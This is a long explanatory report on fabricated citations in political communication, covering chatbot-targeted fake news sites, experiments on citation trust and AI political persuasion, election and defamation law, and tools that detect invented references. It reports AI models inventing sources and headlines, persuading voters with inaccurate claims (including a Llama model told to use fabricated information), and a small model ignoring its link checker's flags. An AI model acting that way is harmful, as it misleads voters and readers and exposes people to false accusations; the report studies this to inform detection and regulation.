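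None of this identifies the operator or links the network to a campaign. JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the sites promoted, told NPR that she was not behind them and did not know who was. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee also denied involvement. McCann and three Democratic political action committees did not respond, which is not evidence that they were responsible. A supporter could have built the sites without telling any candidate.

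Allies of both parties have previously published partisan material on sites that look like local or independent news outlets, and reporters have sometimes been able to trace them. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites, with names such as the *Milwaukee Metro Times*, that mixed local sports and other community news with material favoring Democrats. In August 2026, Legum's *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* traced six sites to One Nation, a group allied with Senate Republicans that does not have to disclose its donors. One of them, the *Alaska Navigator*, called itself "independent news" while praising the state's Republican senator.

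One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on Facebook and other Meta platforms to advertise its sites. Legum was able to identify the network because those advertisements had to name their buyer. A chatbot's citation requires neither payment nor such a disclosure, so an operator who reaches voters through ChatGPT is harder to trace than one who buys advertisements.

A site's registration date can be a better clue to its age than the dates on its articles. The *Alaska Navigator* carried an article dated January 2026, which made the outlet look older than it was. Public records showed that its owner had registered the address only that March. The site's source code showed that someone had added the article with a tool for generating dummy content.

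Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to adapt their message to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. She suggested disclosing who pays for the sites, or at least that they are connected. A notice on the sites would reach ChatGPT's users only if ChatGPT included it in its answer or they opened the link.

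## Experiments on how readers respond to citations

Readers who never open a citation see only that the claim has a source. Researchers have tested whether seeing a source is enough to make people trust a chatbot's answer, and whether talking with chatbots changes people's political opinions. None of the experiments below showed people a campaign leaflet with a fabricated source, so they provide only indirect evidence about cases like the Philadelphia headlines.

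### Trust in answers with real and random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment from March 2024 with 303 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, which passed the questions to ChatGPT and showed up to three sentences of each answer. The answers had no citations, one citation or five, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

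The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education, politics and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, so answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none.

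Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. The 0.13-point difference alone is weak evidence for this, because the ratings vary enough that it could be due to chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are.

However, the 0.27-point penalty for random citations is hard to explain. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same. To lower the overall average by 0.27 points, random links would have had to lower the ratings of the checked answers by roughly 2.7 points. But checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the level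 for relevant links. Much of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the two groups of people. If so, the best estimate is that any citation, relevant or not, raises trust by about 0.4 points among readers who don't check it.

Checking seems to remove this benefit, since participants trusted the random-citation answers they had checked no more than answers without citations. They also checked more often when their trust was low. The researchers take this as a sign that skeptical people look at sources, but seeing an irrelevant address could also make people skeptical. The researchers counted looking at an address as checking and didn't record whether anyone read the page.

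Participants rated answers to political questions higher than other answers, by about 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that people ask political questions in ways that fit what they already believe, but the study did not test this.

The experiment does not show whether a citation makes a *false* claim more believable, since the researchers did not vary whether the answers were true. The random links also led to real pages, so they were unsupported citations rather than fabricated sources, though a reader who never opened them could not tell the difference. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which readers found news articles with explicit citations more credible.

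### Choosing between two answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger dataset, which records which of two answers people prefer. Users of a public website asked a question and saw answers from two unnamed models with web search. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected more than 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes for the better answer.

The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. In simplified form:

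log(odds that a user prefers answer A to answer B) = difference in the models' general strength + β × (normalized difference in a feature of the answers)

The coefficient (β) for the number of citations was 0.209. If two answers are otherwise equal, a normalized difference of one unit in the number of citations raises the chance that a user will prefer the answer with more citations from 50% to about 55%.

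To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, the team had a language model check each claim in about 800 conversations against the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of claims with a supporting citation and 0.27 for the number with an irrelevant one, so users apparently rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The number of citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

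Miroyan and colleagues warn that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334), which have room for more citations of every kind. A model that searches more thoroughly may also write better answers and cite more pages. The votes therefore don't prove that adding an irrelevant link would make the same answer more popular, but they are consistent with the trust experiment, in which most people could not have known whether a citation was relevant.

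The two studies differ on whether more citations are better. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, five citations did no better than one, but each participant saw only one format. Search Arena users saw two answers side by side, so a difference in the number of citations was easier to notice.

### How often readers open the links

Citations can mislead in this way only if few people check them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students looked at references most often in ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were less accurate. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but ordinary users might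 click even less, since the students had been told to evaluate the answers.

Browsing records suggest that readers rarely click on cited sources, at least on Google. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzes the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits when a summary was present and 15% when it was not.

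People report clicking far more often than Pew measured. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked on the links. If that third clicked only one time in five, the overall rate would still be more than 6%. The surveys covered different countries, and Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, but people probably also overestimate how often they check.

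Figures for chatbots come mostly from self-reports. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people in 27 countries always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The share is this low because only 9% use chatbots for news at all, and among chatbot users it is 42%, according to the journalism network GIJN. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey for a publishers' trade body in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links.

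Chatbot users who click on links are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Those readers have the best chance of discovering a false citation. Citations in a printed leaflet are harder to check because the reader has to type in the address or search for the headline. None of these figures covers leaflets or policy papers.

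### Conversations that change political opinions

Trusting an answer is different from changing one's mind about a policy. The largest experiments on AI and political persuasion tested conversations with a chatbot, not campaign leaflets with false footnotes. They varied what the chatbot argued and how it argued, but did not test the effect of citations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their opinions afterwards with those of a control group that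 had no persuasive conversation.

The model received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. It also did better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values.

The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Instructions that led to more of these claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This figure does not prove that each claim had that effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. The advantage of the instruction to use facts is stronger evidence because they assigned that instruction at random.

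The number of false claims also rose with the total number of claims. The table shows the percentage of claims that an automated checker rated as accurate. The checker's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Model | Told to use facts and evidence | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72 | 82 |

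David Rand of MIT, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. He said that a model that needs a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones."

In one part of the experiment, the researchers tested whether false claims persuade better by telling a Llama model to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than when told to use facts, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a difference between true and false claims. The results better support the conclusion that people did not reliably reject false claims, since models that made many inaccurate claims still persuaded them.

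The researchers also tested a 200-word persuasive message with no conversation, a format closer to a leaflet. GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in such a message, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. The corresponding figure for GPT-4.5 is also about 7. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

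Other experiments confirm that AI-written text can persuade without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages changed attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found a clear advantage for conversation, but both results are consistent with a leaflet having some effect.

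### Conversations about candidates

Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues published a study of this in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Science News, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in late summer 2024 and then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored one of them. A chatbot for the other side shifted people's ratings by roughly two to four points out of 100. The effect was weaker but still measurable a month later, and the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Rand told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect."

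The researchers found larger shifts, of about 10 points, when they repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai noted that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

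These effects can't be carried over to campaign leaflets. Participants were taking part in a study and knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, while voters may give a leaflet a few seconds or throw it away. Readers also know that a leaflet comes from one side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A citation to an independent newspaper could help a campaign overcome similar doubts, which would make a fabricated citation especially valuable, but none of these experiments tested this.

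### What a correction can undo

Readers may keep believing a claim after someone exposes its source as false. Ecker et al. (2024) describe a robust finding, the continued influence effect, that people often keep using misinformation in their reasoning even after a credible correction. Corrections are still worthwhile because they generally reduce belief in a specific claim more than advance training in spotting misinformation does.

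That research concerns corrections of false claims, while exposing a fabricated source corrects only the citation. After the Philadelphia headlines turned out to be invented, the sheriff's campaign maintained that everything else on the page was accurate. A reader who is told that an article does not exist loses a reason to believe the claim but does not learn whether it is false. Belief in the claim may therefore survive this kind of correction more easily than it would survive a correction that supplies the true facts, though this is an inference.

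### The liar's dividend

Exposure could also help politicians who have done something wrong. If voters know that some news articles are invented, a politician may find it easier to dismiss a true one as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain from such false denials, a benefit called the liar's dividend.

Schiff and colleagues ran survey experiments in which Americans learned about a political scandal and the politician's response. Falsely calling the report misinformation increased support for the politician among voters of different parties, and did so more than apologizing or saying nothing. The false claims worked against written reports but had little effect against video, which is worrying here because fabricated sources are almost always written.

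*Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research, reports that fact-checking can eliminate the support a politician gains by calling a story fake. A newspaper accused of inventing a story could publish its evidence, although some voters would see only the accusation.

The experiments show that false denials can work, but they do not show that cases like the one in Philadelphia make them work better. To test that, researchers would have to tell some participants about a real case of fabricated headlines before they read the scandal and the denial, then compare them with participants who had not heard about the case. If the first group believed the denial more often, learning about fabricated sources would have added to the liar's dividend.

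### Whether invented headlines erode trust

After the Philadelphia case, media scholars predicted that invented headlines would weaken trust in the press and public officials. The University of Oxford reports that 37% of people surveyed in 48 countries and territories in 2026 trusted the news, the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. The survey does not show whether fabricated sources contributed to the decline, because it did not ask whether respondents had come across one. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and many other things could have caused the decline.

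The experiments give the prediction little support. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation did not reduce general trust in the media. Ding and colleagues found that people who had checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less. Neither experiment comes close to testing the prediction, because the first studied politicians' denials rather than invented headlines, and the second used irrelevant links, which are less alarming than nonexistent articles. They do suggest that a single bad experience need not reduce a person's trust in everything else they read.

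Repeated exposure could have a cumulative effect that one short experiment would miss. A false citation could also reduce readers' trust only in the newspaper it names, not in news generally. The prediction of a broad loss of trust is plausible but untested.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether a fabricated citation makes a false claim more believable, researchers would need to vary the claim and the citation separately. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) does this, but with language models instead of human readers. It pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, with about 55,000 prompts for each of the four combinations, and also presents every claim without a citation.

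An equivalent experiment with people could use political leaflets. Each participant would read one leaflet containing a true or false claim. The claim would have no citation, cite a real article that doesn't support it, or cite an article that doesn't exist. For true claims, a fourth version could cite a real article that supports them. Participants would rate the claim, the candidate and any newspaper cited. The researchers would also record whether participants tried to look up the article.

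The most important comparison would be between a false claim with a fabricated source and the same claim with no source. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, one citation had an effect of 0.37 points on a scale where ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the effect here is as large, the usual formula for comparing two averages gives about 640 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. This is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than a hundred times as many people in total.

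The researchers could then tell a random half of the participants that the cited article does not exist, and question everyone again a month later. This would show how much of the claim's influence remains, and whether trust falls in the candidate, the newspaper or the news in general. At the end they would have to tell all participants which claims were false. Because of the continued influence effect, even that might not fully undo the leaflets' influence.

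## The rules that apply to publishers of invented sources

A campaign that publishes a fabricated source may violate its agreement with the chatbot's developer, an election law or the law of defamation. These rules were written mostly to address other problems, such as mass-produced propaganda and faked recordings, so publishing an invented footnote often breaks none of them.

### OpenAI's usage policies

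OpenAI's usage policies, as revised on January 10, 2024, banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. Five days later, OpenAI (2024) said it was still studying how well its tools could persuade individuals and did not yet allow anyone to build campaign applications with them. The same day, a researcher working with Mozilla (2024) used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to generate personalized campaign ads in about five minutes.

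The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20, 2026. It still bans political campaigning and lobbying, and also bans defamation and "deceit." OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may still use ChatGPT for internal briefings, research summaries and talking points that a person will deliver, but not for campaign emails, social media posts or fake testimonials.

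A consultant who asks ChatGPT for news coverage to include in an internal memo is therefore within the rules. Copying the invented headlines onto a public page, as apparently happened in Rochelle Bilal's campaign, may break them. If the person who copies the headlines knows they are false, the ban on deceit applies. If the person didn't check, it is much less clear that anyone has broken a rule, because the usage policies do not require users to verify sources. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's separate terms of use came closer to requiring this, telling users to evaluate output for accuracy before sharing it.

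OpenAI has enforced its election rules in more flagrant cases. In January 2024 it banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction* quotes a spokesperson saying the developer had knowingly violated the rules. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company investigates covert influence operations and closes accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers one such investigation, of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister.

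An invented footnote is harder to police because the user's request may be innocent, the chatbot makes the error, and OpenAI generally cannot see whether the user looked up the source before publishing the footnote.

### State laws on AI in elections

By July 2026, 31 American states had passed laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) notes that no federal law covered AI-generated political advertisements as of June 2026. In *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, Larkin (2025) compared the first 18 state laws and found that most covered audio, images and video. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under these laws in the 2024 elections.

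Minnesota's law covers a typical range of media. Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a deepfake as "any video recording, motion-picture film, sound recording, electronic image, or photograph," or something substantially derived from one, that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. A made-up newspaper reference is none of these. A campaign could put the reference in an electronic image of a fake front page, but the image would still have to depict somebody's speech or conduct to qualify as a deepfake.

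A few states use broader wording. The table compares Minnesota's law with provisions from the Florida Legislature, the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *Political communication* section of the state's election law. The Maryland provisions have been in force since June 1, 2026.

| Provision | Media covered | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, deepfakes | Video, sound, images and material derived from them | Realistic depiction of a person without consent, shared close to a convention or during voting, to injure a candidate or influence the result |
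| Maryland, deepfakes | Images, audio and video | Realistic but false depiction of a person, used to influence voters or mislead them about elections |
| Maryland, election misinformation | Any | False or misleading information about voting procedures, results or voting rights |
| Florida, AI label | Images, video, audio, graphics and other digital content | Appears to depict a real person doing something that did not happen, with intent to injure a candidate or deceive about a ballot issue |
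| New York, label for deceptive media | Images, video, audio and text | Looks or sounds real, depicts an event that did not happen, and the publisher knows it is deceptive |

New York's definition is the most promising for text because it explicitly mentions text. An invented article about a bribe could arguably "depict" an event that never occurred. But the rest of the section fits text badly. The prescribed label reads "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated," with no option for an article. Only a candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the material can sue under the section, and a written reference contains neither. The law also requires actual knowledge, so a campaign that carelessly trusted ChatGPT would not have to add a label.

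Maryland's misinformation rule would clearly cover a fabricated article that gave the wrong election date. The state's elections administrator must publish a correction after a credible report and may ask a court to order the article's removal. The rule would not cover an invented article about a candidate's record, the kind a campaign is more likely to want.

A New York bill would have gone further by requiring political communications to disclose AI-made media, including text, according to the New York State Assembly's *Bill Text*. The bill failed in June 2024, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill in Congress, but the version it endorsed in 2024 applied only to audio, images and video.

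### European rules

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, covers printed text as well as video. It focuses on who is behind an ad. Sponsors must identify themselves accurately to the companies that carry their ads. Each ad must have a label that names the sponsor, mentions any election the message concerns and states whether the advertiser used targeting techniques. A longer notice gives the amount spent and where the money came from.

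The regulation doesn't require the sponsor to show that the advertisement is true or that its sources exist. A party could pay to distribute a leaflet with a fabricated newspaper article, label the leaflet correctly and comply in full. Readers and anyone accused in the leaflet would at least know from the label whom to hold responsible.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations to disclose when they use AI to generate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for this duty. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. A policy paper that nobody read before publication would need the disclosure. It is less clear whether correcting the grammar without checking the footnotes counts as review.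 If it does, the paper could contain fabricated sources without any notice that AI had written it.

### False accusations and defamation

Suppose an American election campaign claims in a leaflet that a rival candidate took a bribe, and cites a newspaper article that ChatGPT invented. To win a defamation case, the rival has to show that the campaign communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else and was at fault.

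Distributing the leaflet counts as publication. The campaign can't avoid liability by pointing out that ChatGPT made the accusation first, because a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible as its originator. To prove the accusation false, the rival still has to prove that there was no bribe, because proving that the article does not exist only removes the evidence for one.

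Fault is usually the hardest part of a defamation claim for a politician to prove. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court required public officials to prove "actual malice," and it later extended the rule to candidates and other public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court explained that a reckless publisher must have had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to investigate is not enough.

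A consultant who believed ChatGPT and never looked for the article would therefore probably not count as reckless. But the Court also said in *St. Amant* that recklessness may be found where there are obvious reasons to doubt an informant, and in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) it upheld a verdict against a newspaper that had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The rival could argue that ChatGPT's record of inventing sources is an obvious reason for doubt. The campaign would reply that the test concerns what its staff actually believed about this accusation, and that people rely every day on sources they know can be wrong.

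The campaign's reply seems stronger if nobody noticed anything wrong. It is much weaker if someone clicked on the link, found an error page (as readers of Gemma's accusation against Marsha Blackburn would have), and printed the leaflet anyway. A campaign would also be in trouble if it removed an accusation after reporters questioned the source, as Bilal's campaign did with its favorable headlines, and then put it back.

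Private citizens have an easier case. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may let them recover compensation for actual harm if they prove negligence, and a jury could well find it negligent to accuse someone of a crime without looking up the only source. Unlike a school secretary, Jonathan Turley would probably have to prove actual malice because he is a well-known commentator.

Many fabricated sources give nobody grounds to sue for defamation. Bilal's headlines praised her, and an invented study of school phones contains no accusations. Legal privilege can also protect a false accusation, as it did after an Australian parliamentary committee published the 2023 submission written partly with AI.

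### Walters v. OpenAI

Whether the developer is liable for its chatbot's accusation is a separate question. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely described it as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit was real but had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl worked out that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

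On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and other signs that the answer was unreliable. She also found that Walters had failed to prove negligence or actual malice and had no recoverable damages.

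The ruling comes from a state trial court and does not bind other courts. Some of its reasoning depends on the fact that Riehl had seen the warnings and did not believe the answer. OpenAI would have a harder case to defend if a user believed a similar accusation and acted on it. Meta settled another dispute over a chatbot's accusations, with the activist Robby Starbuck, in August 2025, so that dispute produced no ruling on these questions.

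A campaign can take little reassurance from the decision. Voters who read its leaflet see none of OpenAI's warnings, so they have more reason than Riehl had to take the accusation as fact. The warnings that helped OpenAI could also be used against the campaign, as evidence that its staff had reason to doubt ChatGPT's output.

### A duty to disclose or to check

Since existing law covers so few fabricated sources, legislators could require political publishers to disclose their use of AI or to verify their sources. Disclosure is the more familiar idea. American campaigns must already state who paid for many advertisements, and WashU Law's *Political Media* describes disclosure as the usual approach in state laws on AI in political advertising. A label could prompt readers to look at the footnotes. Colorado's deepfake law also requires the file's metadata to record which tool the creator used.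 A similar record for text would help settle disputes like the one over who or what invented Bilal's headlines.

However, readers could not learn from a label whether a source exists. Andrew Cuomo's housing plan might have needed a label even though the footnote with the ChatGPT tag was sound. A person who invented an article without AI would not need one. If most campaigns use AI for some of their writing, nearly every leaflet could carry the same label. Kuckuk (2025), in testimony to Vermont legislators, said research was unclear on whether AI labels work and that the labels may hurt the campaigns that use them. If so, campaigns would have a reason to hide their use of AI, which is easier with text than with video.

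A duty to verify would address the error itself, whether a person or a machine made it. It would also face a stronger free-speech objection, because the state would be punishing political speech for its content. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down a California law against deceptive audio and visual content about elections. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law was not the least restrictive means of protecting them. He reasoned that defamation law already gave injured people a remedy and that fact-checking could answer many falsehoods.

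Mendez also objected that the law punished false content that harmed candidates but not false content that helped them. A rule on fabricated sources could avoid this flaw by covering both, but it would still have to satisfy the rest of his reasoning. He suggested that a narrower law might cover demonstrably false statements about when and where to vote, or falsehoods that cause a recognized legal harm. The existence of a newspaper article is also easy to prove or disprove, so it is better suited to regulation than the fairness of a political argument. But a fabricated source for a true claim may harm no one, and the threat of a penalty could deter small campaigns from citing anything.

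An invented newspaper article is easier to fact-check than a vaguer falsehood because the named newspaper can check its own archive. But a leaflet that arrives the day before an election may mislead voters before the newspaper responds. California's expert similarly argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract.

The free-speech objection is much weaker for documents that a government publishes in its own name. A health department can require its staff to open every source in a report without restricting anyone else's speech. Courts already impose consequences on witnesses who cite invented sources. A judge excluded Jeff Hancock's declaration, for example. For submissions from the public, a parliamentary committee could ask authors to confirm that they have opened each source they cite. This would burden people who write with AI less than an AI ban would, and it would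 apply equally to references that a person made up.

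## Tests of ways to catch false sources before publication

A rule that authors must open every source is hard to follow for a long report, which can have hundreds of footnotes. Researchers have tested software that does part of the checking, as well as prompts meant to stop models from inventing sources. Nearly all the tests used academic references or research questions, so the results are less reliable for newspaper articles and party documents.

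### Programs that check links

Rao and colleagues released a free program, urlhealth, that automates a simpler version of their audit method. It requests each linked page and, if the page returns a "not found" code, checks the Wayback Machine for a saved copy. It then sorts the links into four groups.

| urlhealth's label | What the program found | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The site delivered a page | The link works, but it may open the wrong page |
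| Dead | "Not found", with an archived copy | Expired link |
| Likely hallucinated | "Not found", with no archived copy | Non-existent link, or a real page that the archive missed |
| Unknown | Any other code, or no connection | A person has to look |

The team gave three models this program as a tool and had them answer 435 questions written by specialists. Each model could test its links, replace the ones that failed and test again. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

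The low final rates are more informative than the size of the drop, because GPT-5.1's failure rate was only 8.5% in the team's main audit. That audit counted every page in the search tool's record, about 46 per question, whereas GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question when it had urlhealth. If the 16.0% also came from the search record, part of the improvement came from citing fewer of the pages found rather than from testing links.

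The trial did not examine whether the replacement pages supported the claims. Alaska's education department replaced a fabricated study with a real one that did not support the department's claim, and a model looking for any working link could do the same.

The tool also helps only if the model acts on the results. In a preliminary run with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller OpenAI model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still failed. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 48 apparently invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A campaign can avoid this problem by running urlhealth on the finished text, since the program works without a language model.

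Depending on the model, 10% to 20% of the links were classed as "unknown", mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block programs. Rao and colleagues checked such links in a browser and found that only 0.3% of the pages were dead where the site had refused the program's request, compared with 47.7% where the program had failed to connect. Anyone checking these links by hand would therefore find dead pages sooner by starting with the failed connections.

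### Looking references up in an index

A program can check academic references by searching bibliographic indexes (databases of published works) and comparing the details. Naser used three indexes and had a model with web search recheck some of the results. A sample included 75 references that the program had confirmed, all of which were real, and 75 that it had classed as hallucinated, 8 of which were also real.

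Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compared a similar program's results with human judgments on 100 references. People agreed with 31 of the 32 references it marked as existing and 29 of the 33 it marked as fabricated. The other 35 matched a record only partly, and people judged 16 of them fabricated and 4 real, but could not settle the remaining 15. A partial match is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a reference.

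A program that checks references should compare authors as well as titles. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that mismatched authors exposed most of the fabricated references in its test. The few that the check missed each happened to resemble one real paper in both title and authors.

Citation-checking tools also flag many real references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found problems in 33, and then ran five tools on all 104.

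| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

How much RefChecker's false alarms matter depends on the number of references. For a briefing with 20 sources, a writer would make perhaps ten unnecessary searches. If a parliamentary committee received 1,000 references, 20 of them false, the tool would flag 19 of the false ones and about 500 real ones at the same rates.

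Checking tools raise false alarms partly because no index is complete. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested models as reference checkers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of real references when it worked from memory and 43.1% when it could call a lookup tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and leaving other cases to a person.

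They also tried running their own lookup program first and sending only the uncertain references to GPT-5.4. This combination caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the real ones. It would probably do worse on other references, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test. Most of the false references in the test were also artificial, and those found in real documents can be harder to catch. Rao and colleagues report that the checker from *CiteAudit* was 97% accurate on generated examples but 90% accurate on cases from real documents.

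Academic indexes usually omit newspaper articles and party manifestos, even genuine ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a search of scholarly databases left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing entries that were probably not academic references reduced this to 2.33%, so more than half of the unmatched entries were probably outside the databases' scope. The researchers treat only the increase in unmatched references since language models arrived as a sign of hallucination, and do not label individual references as hallucinated. A campaign should not accuse a rival of inventing a source based on a failed search in one index.

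### Agreement between models

Naser also tested whether agreement between models can identify real references without an index. If only one of the ten models gave a title, the indexes confirmed it 16.5% of the time. The rate was 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. Giving one model the same request three times also helped. The indexes confirmed 28.6% of the references that appeared once and 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice, probably because guesses vary more than memorized references.

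These figures may be too favorable, because they seem to include the requests in which models chose from a list of real papers. Models from one company can also agree because they have similar training. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models.

Models are also more likely to agree on famous works. A genuine report in the *Harrowford Courier* might appear in only one model's answer, or in none, and a filter based on agreement would discard it. The method is better suited to deciding which references to look up first.

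A third method uses only the text of the reference. Naser trained a program to tell real references from false ones. On references from models it had not seen in training, it scored 0.834 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fabricated references tended to list fewer authors, and 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. These clues would help little with news articles, which usually name one reporter or none.

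### Telling the model to search or to abstain

Telling a model to search does not always have much effect, as Amani and colleagues found with GPT-5.3-chat. Selecting web search in ChatGPT is more direct, and the user can then check that the answer lists sources. The listed pages may still not support the claims.

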